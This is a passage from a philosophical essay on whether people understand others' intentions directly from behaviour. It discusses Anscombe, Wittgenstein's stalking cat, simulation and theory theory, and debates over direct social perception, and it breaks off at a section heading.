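# Understanding Intentions Directly from Behaviour, and Whether It Requires Shared Reactions

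## The question and the terms it needs

People often know what someone is doing, and for what purpose, just by looking. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what sort of knowledge this is. Some think the onlooker infers an unseen state of mind from visible movements. Others think she perceives the intention in the behaviour, or understands it because she and the other person react to the world in the same ways. The disagreement grew out of the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know that other beings think and feel at all. It now also concerns infants, animals and machines.

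A man at a railway station touches the word "London" on the screen of a ticket machine, holds his bank card against the reader and takes the ticket. A woman waiting behind him knows that he is buying a ticket. She also takes it that he means to go to London, and would say so at once if asked. She can draw on what he touches on the screen, the place, her knowledge of how people pay for trains, and perhaps a sense of what she would intend if she did the same. It is much less clear which of these she uses and which she could do without.

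### Three uses of "intention"

The answer depends partly on which intention she has recognised. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) discusses the subject under three headings: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Before leaving the house, the man at the station intended to travel later. At the machine he buys a ticket intentionally, not by accidentally leaning on the screen. He buys it with the further aim of going to London. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" changes its meaning from one case to the next, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) accordingly describes the field's main task as finding what unites them.

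For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it. The question asks for the agent's reason, not for evidence or for a cause, such as the blown fuse that explains why the lights went out. "For no particular reason" still counts as an answer. But the question does not apply if the agent can say "I did not know I was doing that", as a man buying a ticket might if asked why he was holding up the queue. Anscombe had another test for the agent's further aim. A person who does one thing in order to bring about a second cannot calmly accept that the first will not bring it about. If the man agrees that this ticket will not get him to London and buys it anyway, he is not buying it to get to London.

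The line between what someone is doing and why he is doing it also depends on how the action is described. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. Similarly, "he is buying a ticket" describes what the man is doing, but it also explains why he is touching the screen. Anyone who claims that observers see actions and infer aims has to specify where in such a series seeing stops and inference begins.

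Anscombe resisted the thought that intentions are private items behind behaviour, which is encouraged by cases where someone has not yet acted on an intention and an observer has nothing to watch. In her view, an inquiry into intention should look first at what a man actually does, and a true description of what he is doing will usually also describe something he intends. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, doubts that this settles much about what intentions are, since physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, yet electrons do not depend on the blips. The objection is fair, but it does not refute the weaker point that nobody could explain what an intention to act is without mentioning action.

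Philosophers disagree about what intentions are, and this affects what we can say the woman sees. Most philosophers of action now treat an intention as a mental state that helps to explain the behaviour, in which case she needs some way of getting from the behaviour to the state. Michael Thompson and others who follow Anscombe treat intending as being already on the way to doing the thing, however feebly. On that view, a person who watches the man buy his ticket is watching an early stretch of his going to London. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention describes a difficult case for Thompson, in which someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning. He is no longer on the shortest route, so it is hard to say what his intention consists in if not something in his mind, and an onlooker who went only by his path would mistake his intention.

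Richard Moran and Martin Stone point out in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* that Anscombe's first heading is the expression of an intention, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk", whereas most later writers put the having of one. This matters for observers because other people can witness an expression. Ludwig Wittgenstein offered a cat stalking a bird as a natural expression of intention, which suggests that expression does not need words. When an agent cannot say what it is after, or it is doubtful that it means anything, "goal attribution" is the safer term, because it covers any claim about what an agent is trying to bring about.

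### Three accounts of how the observer knows

The traditional account is the argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill gave two grounds for believing that other people have minds. They have bodies like his, and they show the outward signs that he knows feelings cause in his own case. In the station example, the woman has noticed that when she touches a destination and pays, she intends to travel there. She sees someone with a similar body do similar things and concludes that they have a similar intention.

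The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* collects several objections to the argument. The argument generalises from a single person, and nobody could check its conclusion by looking into the other mind. It also assumes that people learn what a mental state is from their own case, which Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, thought was mistaken. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied that one case is enough if it establishes a link between mental states and behaviour. Hyslop later rested the argument on the principle that like causes have like effects, so bodies in similar physical states should produce similar mental states.

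Another objection concerns the argument's starting evidence. If minds are hidden, the observer strictly sees only what the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, calls "colourless movements", a phrase he takes from the behaviourist Clark Hull. A fingertip meets glass, for example, or one piece of plastic approaches another. Duff doubts that anyone could infer anything about intentions from such movements. He thinks he can easily infer that a man intends to go to London from his buying a ticket there, but that inference starts from an action, which already includes an intention. When Duff sees a man punch a woman in a pub, he says, he sees the assault itself and does not need to infer an intention to hit. On his account, the woman watching the purchase sees it directly, and if she infers anything, it is how the purchase fits into a wider pattern.

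Theory theory explains the woman's success by general knowledge. She has beliefs, which she has probably never put into words, about how wants, beliefs and actions are related. For example, people who want to be somewhere and believe they need a ticket to get there tend to buy one. She applies these beliefs to the man and infers the aim that best explains what he did. The idea goes back to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees attribute mental states. Psychologists later tested whether children could represent a false belief, and disagreed about how to explain the change they found at around age four. Some hold that the child revises a naive theory as evidence comes in, and others that a specialised inborn mechanism matures.

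Simulation theorists deny that people understand others mainly by using such a theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal set out the position in two 1986 papers, and Alvin Goldman developed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, people represent the mental processes of others by generating similar processes in themselves, with adjustments for known differences. So the woman imagines herself at the machine and finds herself headed for London. Gordon distinguished this from the argument from analogy, since she imagines being the man in his place rather than asking what she would do there and transferring the result to him. Goldman also allowed for a "low-level" simulation that is neither voluntary nor conscious, which some theorists have attributed to mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when an animal performs an act and when it observes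 a similar one.

Stich and Nichols, in *Folk Psychology*, describe the simulationist's idea as using ourselves as a model for the other person. When the other agent is unlike us, this model misleads unless we correct for the difference. Someone who relies on a theory instead can in principle understand creatures quite unlike herself, provided she has learned enough about them. Many writers now combine the two accounts, however, and a finding that people sometimes simulate would not show that they always have to.

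### What "without inference" can mean

It seemed to the woman that she had not worked anything out. Claims that we understand others directly, without inference, usually start from experiences like hers. These claims can mean at least three things.

In the experiential sense, the claim is that she was not aware of any reasoning. In the justificatory sense, it is that she is entitled to her belief because of what she saw, not because she could derive it from another belief. In the processing sense, it is that nothing resembling inference took place in her brain. Goldman separated the question of justification from how people in fact come to attribute mental states. Krueger, in *Direct Social Perception*, makes the same distinction between an epistemological and an empirical question, and notes that the literature tends to conflate them.

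The station scene shows how the experiential claim can be true while the processing claim is false. Suppose that the woman's brain registers where the finger lands, combines this with what she has learned about ticket machines, and identifies the person as a traveller rather than someone less likely, such as an engineer testing the screen. Steps count as "inference-like" if they take in information and yield a conclusion that goes beyond it, as these do. She need not experience any of them, so she can sincerely say that she just saw the person's intention, and we cannot tell from her report whether the steps occurred. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Adam Waytz, whom Krueger quotes as opponents of direct perception, go further and hold that people leap from behaviour to mental states so routinely that they often seem unaware of it, but her report cannot establish that either.

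Duff argues against unnoticed inferences of this kind. A doctor who sees a mark as a burn may have drawn an inference without noticing, but she can still describe the mark without mentioning heat. If ordinary descriptions of action also contained hidden inferences, we should be able to recover the bare movements they were inferred from. Duff thinks that when we try, we merely adopt a different and rather artificial way of looking. This counts against the idea that the woman's belief rests on premises about movements. It counts less against critics of the processing claim, since an observer's brain can use information about the speed or position of a hand that the observer could never state.

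The justificatory sense is also independent of the other two. Fred Dretske argued that a person can see that someone is angry, without seeing the anger, in conditions where he would not look angry unless he were. This reliability does not depend on how much processing the perception involves. By the same standard, the woman may know directly that the man is buying a ticket. Her judgement that he is going to London is less secure, because he could be buying the ticket for his daughter. If someone raised that possibility, she would have to give reasons, such as his suitcase and his hurrying towards the platform, even though she was not aware of any reasoning when she first made the judgement.

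"Direct understanding" is best used only for recognising an intention without inferring it from evidence noticed separately. This definition leaves open what the brain does, and the observer can still be wrong.

### What observer and agent might share

"Shared reactions" can refer to three different things that the woman and the man at the machine have in common. They have the same bodily repertoire, since both have hands that can point, press and grip, and each could make the other's movements. They also have the same natural responses that nobody has to teach, such as flinching from a blow or looking up at a loud noise. Wittgenstein's "primitive reactions" are of this kind. His example is the way people tend someone who is hurt without first thinking about it. Finally, they have learned the same practices. They know about fares, queues, cards and timetables, and what to do with a ticket.

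Only the last of these lets the woman understand that the man is buying a ticket. A person with ordinary hands and reflexes who had never encountered money or trains would see a man touch a lit panel and pick up a piece of card. Anscombe drew a similar contrast between "the stove is burning" and "the man is paying his gas bill", where the second seems to involve a far more complex kind of doing. Conversely, someone who has never been able to use her hands may know all about tickets. If the man trapped his fingers in the machine and snatched them back, understanding him would depend heavily on natural responses and hardly at all on learned practices.

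Sharing a reaction in any of these ways means being capable of it, whether or not one has it at the time. The German phenomenologist Max Scheler described three responses to a crying child. One person sees the face but does not see it as expressing distress, another sees the distress and remains indifferent, and a third sees it and is moved. The indifferent person has still understood the child, so if understanding depends on shared reactions at all, it cannot depend on feeling what the other feels on each occasion.

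### What the sharing is supposed to do

"You could not understand him unless you shared his reactions" is also ambiguous in a second way, whichever reactions are meant.

The claim that understanding intentions requires shared reactions may be causal, meaning that the shared reaction helps produce the understanding, so an observer without it would fail or do worse. Simulation theorists are committed to some version of this claim. Researchers can test it directly by studying how well people who lack the reaction understand intentions. A decline in speed or accuracy would show that the reaction helps, but not that it is necessary. Defenders of person model theory expect mixed results in any case, since they think people switch between theory, simulation and other strategies, depending partly on how similar the other person is to them.

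The conceptual claim is about what it takes to have the concept of intention. P. F. Strawson argued that people can ascribe experiences to themselves only if they are also prepared to ascribe them to others, so the concepts apply to other people from the beginning. Stanley Cavell, reading Wittgenstein, took our basic relation to others to be a way of responding to them rather than knowledge about them. Someone who follows this line of thought may hold that a being which never treated anyone as trying to do something, never waited its turn or handed over what another was reaching for, would have no concept of intention, however well it predicted how bodies would move. An observer who lacks one reaction does not refute this, since she may have learned the concept among people who have that reaction. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor offer a more serious alternative. They agree that children do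 not learn about mental states by looking inward, but suggest that children learn to explain what people do by their thoughts and feelings, through training or an inborn capacity. It is not obvious that this requires shared reactions.

The final claim, the checking claim, is that shared reactions settle whether an interpretation is correct. It draws on Wittgenstein's argument that where whatever seems right to me is right, "right" has no use. An interpreter needs something beyond her own impression, and the agreement of people who respond as she does is one candidate, but there are others. Duff says that to discern an agent's intention is to grasp, among other things, what he will count as success and what he would do if circumstances changed. The woman could test her view of the man by seeing whether he boards the London train. But if it leaves without him, she has to recognise his dismay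 as dismay, and a defender of the checking claim will say that this requires shared reactions. That would not trouble Robert Pargetter, who thought that a mind could be the best explanation of behaviour even in a species that acts and feels quite unlike us. Andrew Melnyk replied that outward behaviour provides too little evidence for such a conclusion unless the observer also draws on what she knows from her own case.

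## Whether a cat stalking a bird expresses its intention

In §647 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and answered by pointing to a cat stalking a bird and an animal trying to escape. Anscombe, his pupil and translator, thought he was wrong. She agreed that the cat intends to catch the bird and that an onlooker can see this, but denied that the cat's movements express the intention. The disagreement is partly about the word "expression", but philosophers who have tried to settle it have also had to explain how anyone can tell what an animal intends when it cannot say, and what distinguishes a correct answer from a projection.

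### Shame, a tickle and a cat

The cat comes at the end of a group of remarks about shame and memory, which *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) sets out before turning to Anscombe. In §643 Wittgenstein says that someone who is ashamed of an incident is ashamed of the whole thing, including his words and his poisonous tone. An objector suggests that he is really ashamed of the intention with which he acted. Wittgenstein replies, "didn't the intention lie also in what I did?", and adds that the whole background of the incident justifies the shame. *Avoir et exprimer des intentions* (Aucouturier, 2012) gives the milder example of a man who meant to steal his neighbour's dessert while the neighbour's back was turned. If he later feels ashamed of having meant to do it, he is seeing the episode differently, not identifying a sensation he had at the table.

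In §646 Wittgenstein considers the idea that a particular tickle might have accompanied each of his intentions. He then immediately gives the example of the cat, which shifts attention from inner accompaniments to behaviour, because we can see that a cat is after a bird without knowing what it feels. Wittgenstein also notes a connection with statements about sensations. He held that we can talk about inner processes only if they have outward criteria. On Aucouturier's reading, this also applies to intention, so nobody could grasp what intention is without grasping the behaviour characteristic of it.

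Human intentions usually need more background than the cat's. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, cites §337, where Wittgenstein says that he could not intend to play chess if the game did not exist. She also discusses §659, where he asks why he should want to tell someone about an intention as well as about what he did, and answers that he wants to reveal something about himself that goes beyond what happened at the time. A cat's intention doesn't depend on customs, and the cat has nothing to confide. Because almost everything that bears on its intention is visible, the cat is a good example against the view that an intention is a sensation like a tickle, but a poor guide to intentions like a chess player's.

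### Anscombe's objection

The objection belongs to a discussion of how "I am going to be sick" differs from "I am going to take a walk". Anscombe used the cat to help resist the idea that the second sentence expresses something inner. She traced some of the temptation to say that it reports a state of mind to the fact that an intention can exist without any sign of it. A command is essentially a sign, so nobody speaks of "the expression of commanding". People do speak of the expression of intention, which suggests that the words express an inner thing. The cat makes no announcements, yet its intention is plain from what it is doing, so an unexpressed intention is not always hidden.

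Anscombe added that calling the cat's movements an expression of intention would be like saying that a car which stalls is expressing the fact that it will soon stop. She readily ascribed intentions to the cat, though a car has none. The stalling is already part of the car's coming to a stop, just as the crouching and slinking are already the stalking. Saying "I'm going to catch that bird", however, is separate from trying to catch it, and a person can say it without trying. Anscombe held that expressions of intention are always conventional, though she allowed gestures as well as words if they had a conventional meaning. She thought emotions, unlike intentions, also have natural expressions.

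Later in *Intention*, Anscombe explained why we nevertheless ascribe intentions to animals. We describe the further thing an animal is doing in making its immediate movements, just as we say that a man moving his arm is working a pump. In slinking along with its whiskers twitching, the cat is stalking. If someone asks why it is crouching like that, we naturally reply, "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it." Anscombe used this question "Why?" to identify intentional action. Aucouturier observes, however, that we can ask the question only about the cat, since we cannot put it to the cat itself.

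Anscombe's later paper "Under a Description" answers the objection that a creature without language could not have an intention under a description. Her example is a bird that lands on a twig in order to peck at some seed, but someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. There is only one landing, and it is intentional under the description "landing on the twig" but not under the description "landing in bird-lime". She thought the objector imagined the description as somehow written inside the agent, when in fact we supply it. When we say that the bird wanted the twig and not the lime, we do not credit it with any thought about descriptions. We need not even decide whether it believed that landing there was a way of reaching the seed.

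The bird does something other than what it means to do, so the case is a good test of any account of how we recognise animal intentions. Such an account has to explain why we say the bird was after the seed and not the lime it ended up in.

### Two senses of "expression"

Mikel Burley, in a 2012 essay that Richter discusses, thought that Wittgenstein and Anscombe were using "expression" in different senses. A cat cannot voluntarily reveal its intention, but it may still exhibit it. Several other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Charles Taylor contrasted a tired face, from which others can read tiredness, with a welcoming smile, which communicates the welcome. Donald Gustafson, defending Wittgenstein in 1971, said that a determined look expresses determination even though the person is not declaring anything. He argued that if we ascribe intentions to animals, we have no reason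 to deny that they express them naturally.

Richter accepts Burley's distinction but thinks it does not answer Anscombe, who never denied that the cat exhibits its intention. Her point was that intention differs from emotion. She allowed that fear has a natural expression, even though a frightened animal does not voluntarily reveal its fear, so the difference cannot be whether the animal means to communicate. Burley's distinction does not help much with the limed twig either. It lets us say that the bird displays an intention to get the seed, but it does not explain how we know that this is the intention it displays.

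Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, finds a more promising difference in the work of Jean-Jacques Rosat. Someone who sees a spider and screams "I'm scared!" is doing much the same as if he had jumped and cried "Oh!". But if he answers a question about his evening by saying that he intends to go to the cinema, he is informing someone of his plans, not taking a first step towards the cinema or showing how much he loves films. Words can replace the looks and cries that express fear, but an intention to take a walk has no such looks or cries for words to replace. In her earlier paper, Aucouturier asked how the natural expression of an intention to saw a plank would differ from that of an intention to saw a piece off the neighbour's table. Wittgenstein wrote elsewhere that "there is no cry of intention".

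This works better for sawing than for stalking. Aucouturier concedes that intention is a borderline case, since heading for something or stalking it can look like a typical bodily expression of being after it. Anscombe said that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and gave the example of a dog that smells meat behind a door, scratches round the edges and snuffles along the bottom. Anthony Kenny's solution was to say that wanting has a natural expression but intention does not. Taylor went further and argued that people could not communicate their desires by convention unless they could already read them in one another's actions.

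Even if Taylor is right, words for intentions relate to behaviour differently from words for pain. Wittgenstein suggested that a child who has hurt himself learns to use words in place of crying. He also imagined adults teaching a child the words "Now I am going to throw" by saying them and then throwing. This child learns to say the words before throwing, but he still has to throw. Moran and Stone make the general point in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* that a frightened look and "I'm afraid" can convey the same thing, whereas a statement of intention never replaces the behaviour in this way.

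Burley also cited §284, which bears on whether an observer must share an agent's reactions. Wittgenstein asks us there to imagine a stone having sensations, and we do not know where to begin. But when we look at a wriggling fly, the idea of pain suddenly seems to get a foothold. In an earlier draft, *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals* (2017), Richter takes this to mean that how we apply our concepts depends both on our reactions and on the features of the things we react to. These reactions are the observer's, and the fly need not react as we do, beyond squirming in a way that reminds us of a person in pain.

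### Whether a mistake requires words

Moran and Stone thought that verbal expressions of intention introduce something that no natural behaviour could provide. As Richter explains their argument, someone who said she was happy and is now sad has not made a mistake, because her mood has changed. If she said she would catch a certain train and then missed it, she may have been lying or have changed her mind, but she may also have failed to do what she intended. Her statement sets a standard that her later conduct can fall short of. Anscombe, taking up a remark from Theophrastus, gave the example of writing something other than what one thinks one is writing. In that case the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement, since we fault the action for not agreeing with the words rather than the words for misdescribing the action.

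Someone can also contradict an announcement before anything happens, but a cat crouching in the grass has made no claim to contradict. If I say that I am going for a walk and you know that I will not go, then, as Aucouturier notes in discussing Anscombe, you know that what I said would happen will not happen.

So far the argument seems right, but Moran and Stone drew a stronger conclusion from it. They said that the cat's movements "indicate only what it actually goes on to do", just as an engine's behaviour indicates that a car will stop only if the car does stop. Richter replies that a cat may go on to walk into a trap, even though its earlier movements did not indicate an intention to do that. If it was going for the bait, its real intention may have been quite obvious. The same is true of the bird, which went on to land in bird-lime.

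In their own account of the limed twig, human speakers apply the descriptions under which the landing is intentional. We look for a description that makes the bird's behaviour intelligible, given what we know it is seeking and what it regards as good for itself. Richter reports that Martin Gustafsson (not the Donald Gustafson who defended Wittgenstein in 1971) objected in *Anscombe's Bird, Wittgenstein's Cat* (2016) that this is circular, because the problem was to explain how we know what the bird is seeking.

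Moran and Stone recognised that we sometimes see a mistake without hearing a statement. They mentioned a man brushing a wall with a paintbrush that he has forgotten to dip in paint, and called this barking up the wrong tree. They thought it important that we grasp a description which a human being could give in answer to the question "why?". The man with the brush could give one, and could correct us if we had misunderstood him, but a dog barking at an empty tree could not. Gustafsson argued that if only a verbal expression could settle what the dog was after, any intention we ascribed to it would be arbitrary, and animal intention would be an "anthropomorphic fiction".

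He concluded that the behaviour itself must show what would count as getting it right, which seems correct. We can see that the dog has the wrong tree because we can see that it is after an animal that is not there. Moran and Stone have shown that a statement allows a person to commit herself in advance and be held to it, but not that an agent without words cannot make a mistake.

### What is good for a bird, and what a dog will eat

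Gustafsson turned to biology to explain how an animal's behaviour could show its intention without our merely projecting that intention onto it. According to Richter, he took Anscombe to rely on an idea, influenced by Aristotle and Aquinas, of what is good for a creature of a given kind. On this reading, the bird intended to peck at the seed because pecking at seed is good for birds of that kind. It landed in the lime unintentionally because getting stuck hinders the aims it has as such a bird. Likewise, we can describe the cat as stalking because catching birds is good for cats and because cats have the sense organs they need to aim at a bird.

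Richter doubts that Anscombe held this view, and his counterexamples suggest that it is wrong. A dog may very obviously be trying to eat some chocolate, even though chocolate can be toxic to dogs. It is not trying to do so under the description "eating something bad for me", but its aim is still clear. It may be equally obvious that a dog is chasing a ball, whether or not this does dogs any good. And a person who could not tell one species of bird from another might still see that a bird was pecking at seed.

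Gustafsson could reply that eating is good for dogs and that the dog wants the chocolate as food. But we could not tell from this whether the dog was after the chocolate or a biscuit next to it. We would find that out by watching where it put its nose. We have to identify the dog's aim in some other way before we can relate it to what is good for dogs.

An unintended result does not have to be harmful. Richter imagines withdrawing cash from the nearest machine, which happens to be the second one ever installed in the city. He probably does not intend to use the city's second cash machine, but doing so does him no harm. Similarly, if the bird-lime did not work and the bird flew off unhurt, the bird would still not have meant to land in it. This is a serious problem for Gustafsson's account, which uses the harm to the bird to explain why we call its landing unintentional.

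Richter himself answers that we should look and see. If a bird lands on a twig, moves along it to some seed and pecks, then the seed is its end, in the sense of both where it stopped and what its goal was. He allows that odd cases may require some knowledge of biology. If the bird is a sea eagle, which we know does not peck at seed, it may be unusually hungry, brain-damaged or doing something else. This knowledge helps with puzzling cases, but we do not need it every time.

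This is closest to Anscombe's "see, its eye is fixed on it", and it deals easily with the dog and the chocolate. The limed twig is harder for it than Richter suggests. A bird that sticks fast as soon as it lands has stopped at the lime, which is not its goal. An observer who saw only the landing might not know whether the bird had come for the seed or simply to perch. She would know more if she had seen it hopping from twig to twig and pecking at seed on each, and if it now struggled to get free. She can still see all of this, but only by watching over time.

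Gustafsson is also partly right to mention sense organs, because the direction of the cat's eye would mean nothing to someone who did not know that animals see with their eyes. Richter is right that the observer needs no special knowledge of feline welfare, but the observer does use some very ordinary knowledge. Psychologists disagree about whether the observer then perceives the intention or quickly infers it.

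### An act cannot lie, but an observer can be wrong

Gustafsson had another explanation for why Anscombe refused to say that the cat expresses its intention. In ordinary speech we call one thing an expression of another only if the two are distinct. The cat's intention to catch the bird exists only in its stalking, and without that intention the same movements would not be stalking. He therefore thought the connection "too tight" for the stalking to count as an expression. A person's intention is easier to separate from what she does and says, because she can form it long before she acts, abandon it without acting, or lie about it.

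So on Gustafsson's view, an act cannot be a lie about the intention it embodies. Richter gives the example of walking down a certain street to make someone think he is going to a museum. Saying "I'm going to the museum" would have been a lie. The walk is also deceptive, but it is a real act with a real aim, which is to deceive. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals* points out that pain is different, because someone can grimace without feeling any pain.

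Richter says that the man's walk unavoidably, if unwittingly, shows his intention to deceive. This is true only in a fairly limited sense. The walk must embody his intention, because that intention is part of what makes it the act it is. But the person he is trying to fool sees a man on his way to the museum, and if the trick works, she is wrong about what he is up to. What she sees could be part of a museum visit or part of a deception, and she may not have seen enough to know which. If he had stated his intention, she would at least have known which intention he claimed to have, although the claim could be false.

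Animals have less scope to conceal their intentions in this way. Richter thinks it makes no sense to ascribe an intention to an animal whose behaviour reveals nothing of it. A person can decide in March to leave their job in June and give no sign of it until then, but we would not know what it meant to say that a cat had hidden an intention for months.

Some philosophers conclude that human and animal intentions differ in kind. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, already described a substantial contrast between the natural manifestations of intention in animals and the conventional expressions of language users. Richter disagrees, citing Anscombe's remark that the bird's lack of language has no bearing on whether its landing was intentional under one description and not another. He thinks the only difference is that human beings can express their intentions. This is hard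 to deny for the bird, but Anscombe's account of people relies heavily on their ability to say what they are doing. McGinn suggests that she wanted to show something essential about human beings, who can explain and criticise their own actions. Wittgenstein had no such project, which may be why he was less concerned with drawing a boundary between the speaker and the cat.

Gustafsson thought Anscombe was recommending that philosophers avoid the phrase "natural expression of intention", in case it led people to think of intentions as inner states rather like pains. Richter now agrees with Anscombe that the phrase is potentially misleading, although he notes that Wittgenstein used it only once and that nobody is known to have been misled. In 2017 he was more lenient and suggested that Wittgenstein may have made no error, since he was trying to move his readers away from the same picture. The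 earlier verdict seems fairer, because Wittgenstein introduced the cat to stop people looking for an inner item.

Moran and Stone noticed that, on Anscombe's usage, a person does not express an intention merely by acting, just as the cat does not express one by stalking. So a man who touches "London" on the screen, pays and takes his ticket without a word has expressed no intention, even though the woman behind him can see that he means to buy a ticket.

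## Whether you can see that a friend wants a drink

A friend gets up from the sofa, opens the refrigerator and reaches for a bottle of beer. According to Krueger, anyone watching can see that he wants one, just as they can see joy in a child's laughter or sadness in someone's slumped shoulders. Krueger means this literally, and denies that the desire is a hidden cause that onlookers have to infer from the reaching.

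Defenders of this view call it direct social perception. The best known, besides Krueger, are Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, who draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people have it. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, Gallagher (2008) set the view against theory theory and simulation theory because each holds that an observer needs more than perception to understand another person. Krueger thinks both theories rest on an "unobservability principle": if mental states are events inside the skull, only their owner has access to them, and everyone else has to infer or simulate them.

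Krueger does not claim that every state of mind is visible. He accepts that people need other methods to detect irony or an ulterior motive, or to understand someone they can barely make out in bad light. The friend at the refrigerator is supposed to be an easy case, so if people cannot see that the friend wants a drink, they are unlikely to be able to see many other desires and intentions.

### How a desire could be visible

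Krueger's own defence, developed with Søren Overgaard, is that some mental states have parts outside the head. On this account, the reach for the bottle is part of the friend's wanting a beer, so anyone who sees the reach sees part of the wanting. His evidence concerns emotions. People with Moebius syndrome, who are born with facial paralysis, often describe their emotional lives as diminished, and one man said he thought happy or thought sad rather than feeling it. A patient with Bell's palsy, which paralyses the face later in life, described an "emotional limbo" that lifted over several months as his face recovered. People with severe spinal injuries report weaker fear and anger. Krueger concludes that removing an emotion's expression removes part of the emotion.

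These reports are also what we would expect if expressions were separate from emotions but strengthened them. It is unclear whether the reports apply to a friend's desire for a drink, since someone who cannot reach for a beer presumably wants one as much as anyone else.

Joel Smith proposed a more modest account, based on Edmund Husserl's analysis of perception. Someone looking at an apple sees only the front, but she experiences a whole apple because she expects to see the back if she turns it round. Smith thinks that another person's misery can be present to us in a similar way, even though we strictly see only a frown, and that further behaviour confirms it. In the kitchen, the onlooker expects the friend to open the bottle and drink. Krueger objects that this concedes too much, since the onlooker still sees only behaviour. The two cases do differ, because she could look at the back of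 the apple, but if she keeps watching the friend she will only see more behaviour. Smith's account does explain, though, why her impression of what the friend wants can turn out wrong a minute later.

Gallagher gives more weight to what people can learn to perceive. In his example, he could open his eyes and see a red mass, or he could see his car. Both perceptions are direct in his sense because he adds nothing to either, but the second is "smarter", meaning that it contains more information. Similarly, he thinks we normally see someone reaching for a cake, not just a hand moving towards a table. Albert Newen adds that what people know about their society affects how they see emotional expressions, and that people can train themselves to see intentions and other complex features of the world. Someone who had never come across a refrigerator might see the friend open a cold white cupboard.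 Training plausibly makes this difference, but a theory theorist can agree and say that the training provides a theory.

Others compare a state of mind to a melody, which stays the same in a new key even if every note has changed. On this view, joy is a pattern of a smile, a relaxed posture, certain words and a setting, and we perceive the whole pattern at once. Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, suggest that intentional actions also have a structure that observers can perceive, which they take from Anscombe's series of means and ends. For example, the friend opens the refrigerator as a step in having a beer. The comparison with music also suggests a problem, because the first steps of an action may fit several intentions, just as many tunes begin with the same few notes.

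### Whether the view turns into behaviourism

In 2011 the philosopher Pierre Jacob presented defenders of direct perception with a dilemma. If a person's expressive behaviour does not constitute his mental state, then an onlooker sees only behaviour, and the view is no improvement on the theories it was meant to replace. If it does, then wanting a beer is nothing more than behaviour such as reaching for one. That is behaviourism, and it leaves out what the wanting is like for the friend, which phenomenologists care about more than almost anyone.

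Krueger replies that "constitutes" can mean "is part of" as well as "amounts to". Behaviour can be part of a mental state, as the tip is part of an iceberg, while nobody else sees the other parts. This answers both the charge of behaviourism and an objection from Ken Aizawa, who pointed to surgical patients who were paralysed but awake and in great pain. If behaviour is only one part of some mental states, the inner parts may well continue without it.

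W. E. S. McNeill raised a further objection to the iceberg reply. A person can see some of the trees in a wood without seeing the wood, so seeing part of someone's anger may not amount to seeing the anger. Overgaard replied that trees are members of a collection, whereas an expression is a component of an organised whole, and some components are so important that seeing them is seeing the whole. In Krueger's example, a visitor who has toured the main buildings of the University of Exeter has seen the university, even though she missed many parts of it. She would not have seen it if Krueger had only shown her a pebble from outside his office.

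This reply is reasonable for a furious face. It works less well for the friend, because people reach for bottles for other reasons, such as clearing out the refrigerator. Similarly, a visitor shown a lecture hall that could belong to any of several universities would not know which university she had seen, however important the hall was to it.

### Which of his intentions the onlooker sees

In *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, Spaulding argues that the view fails even in what should be its best case. She chose intentions because, unlike most beliefs and desires, they are closely connected with action. Following Elisabeth Pacherie, she distinguishes three kinds. A future-directed intention, such as to call her father on his birthday, leaves the details open. A present intention is to call him here and now, on this phone. A motor intention guides her finger's movement, and she has little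 or no conscious control over it. The friend may have decided at work to have a beer this evening, may now intend to drink the one in front of him, and has a motor intention that steers his hand to the neck of the bottle.

Spaulding agrees that an onlooker can see the motor intention. We see a hand as grasping something, without inferring it, and we anticipate where it will go next. But hardly anyone denies this, and even a follower of Descartes, who thought that people have immediate access only to their own minds, could accept it. Spaulding finds it highly implausible that we see the other intentions. Suppose you see a woman reach for her phone, and you know that today is her father's birthday and that she reliably calls her family on such occasions. You still have to infer that she is calling him, because she could be calling someone else. And if her phone were missing, she could intend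 to call him now without showing any sign of it.

Zahavi replies to the first of these points that relying on background knowledge and context does not turn perception into inference, because we also rely on them when we see a coffee cup. Spaulding therefore considers whether beliefs about intentions could be "basic perceptual beliefs", which are justified without support from other beliefs. She thinks beliefs about present intentions fail Jack Lyons's test for this, which requires that the belief come from a perceptual system that works automatically, outside consciousness and without taking beliefs as its input. For example, when a woman rummages in her bag at a restaurant, you can choose whether to wonder what she is looking for. If you do, you may notice that the waiter has just brought the bill and infer that she wants her wallet.

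The restaurant example shows that we sometimes infer a present intention, but not that we always do. We sometimes have to work out what a shape in the fog is, but that doesn't mean we infer the presence of every cup we see. The missing phone example also doesn't show that present intentions never have a visible part. Krueger could reply, as he did about the paralysed patients, that a state which is entirely internal on one occasion may include behaviour on another.

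So Spaulding's second option is less hopeless than she suggests, at least for some present intentions. The friend intends to take this bottle out of this refrigerator now. That is more than a motor intention to close his fingers round its neck, and the onlooker can see it about as plainly as she can see anything people do. Spaulding's argument does cast doubt on whether the onlooker can also see why he is taking the bottle out, which Krueger's example was supposed to include.

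### Whether theory theorists could agree

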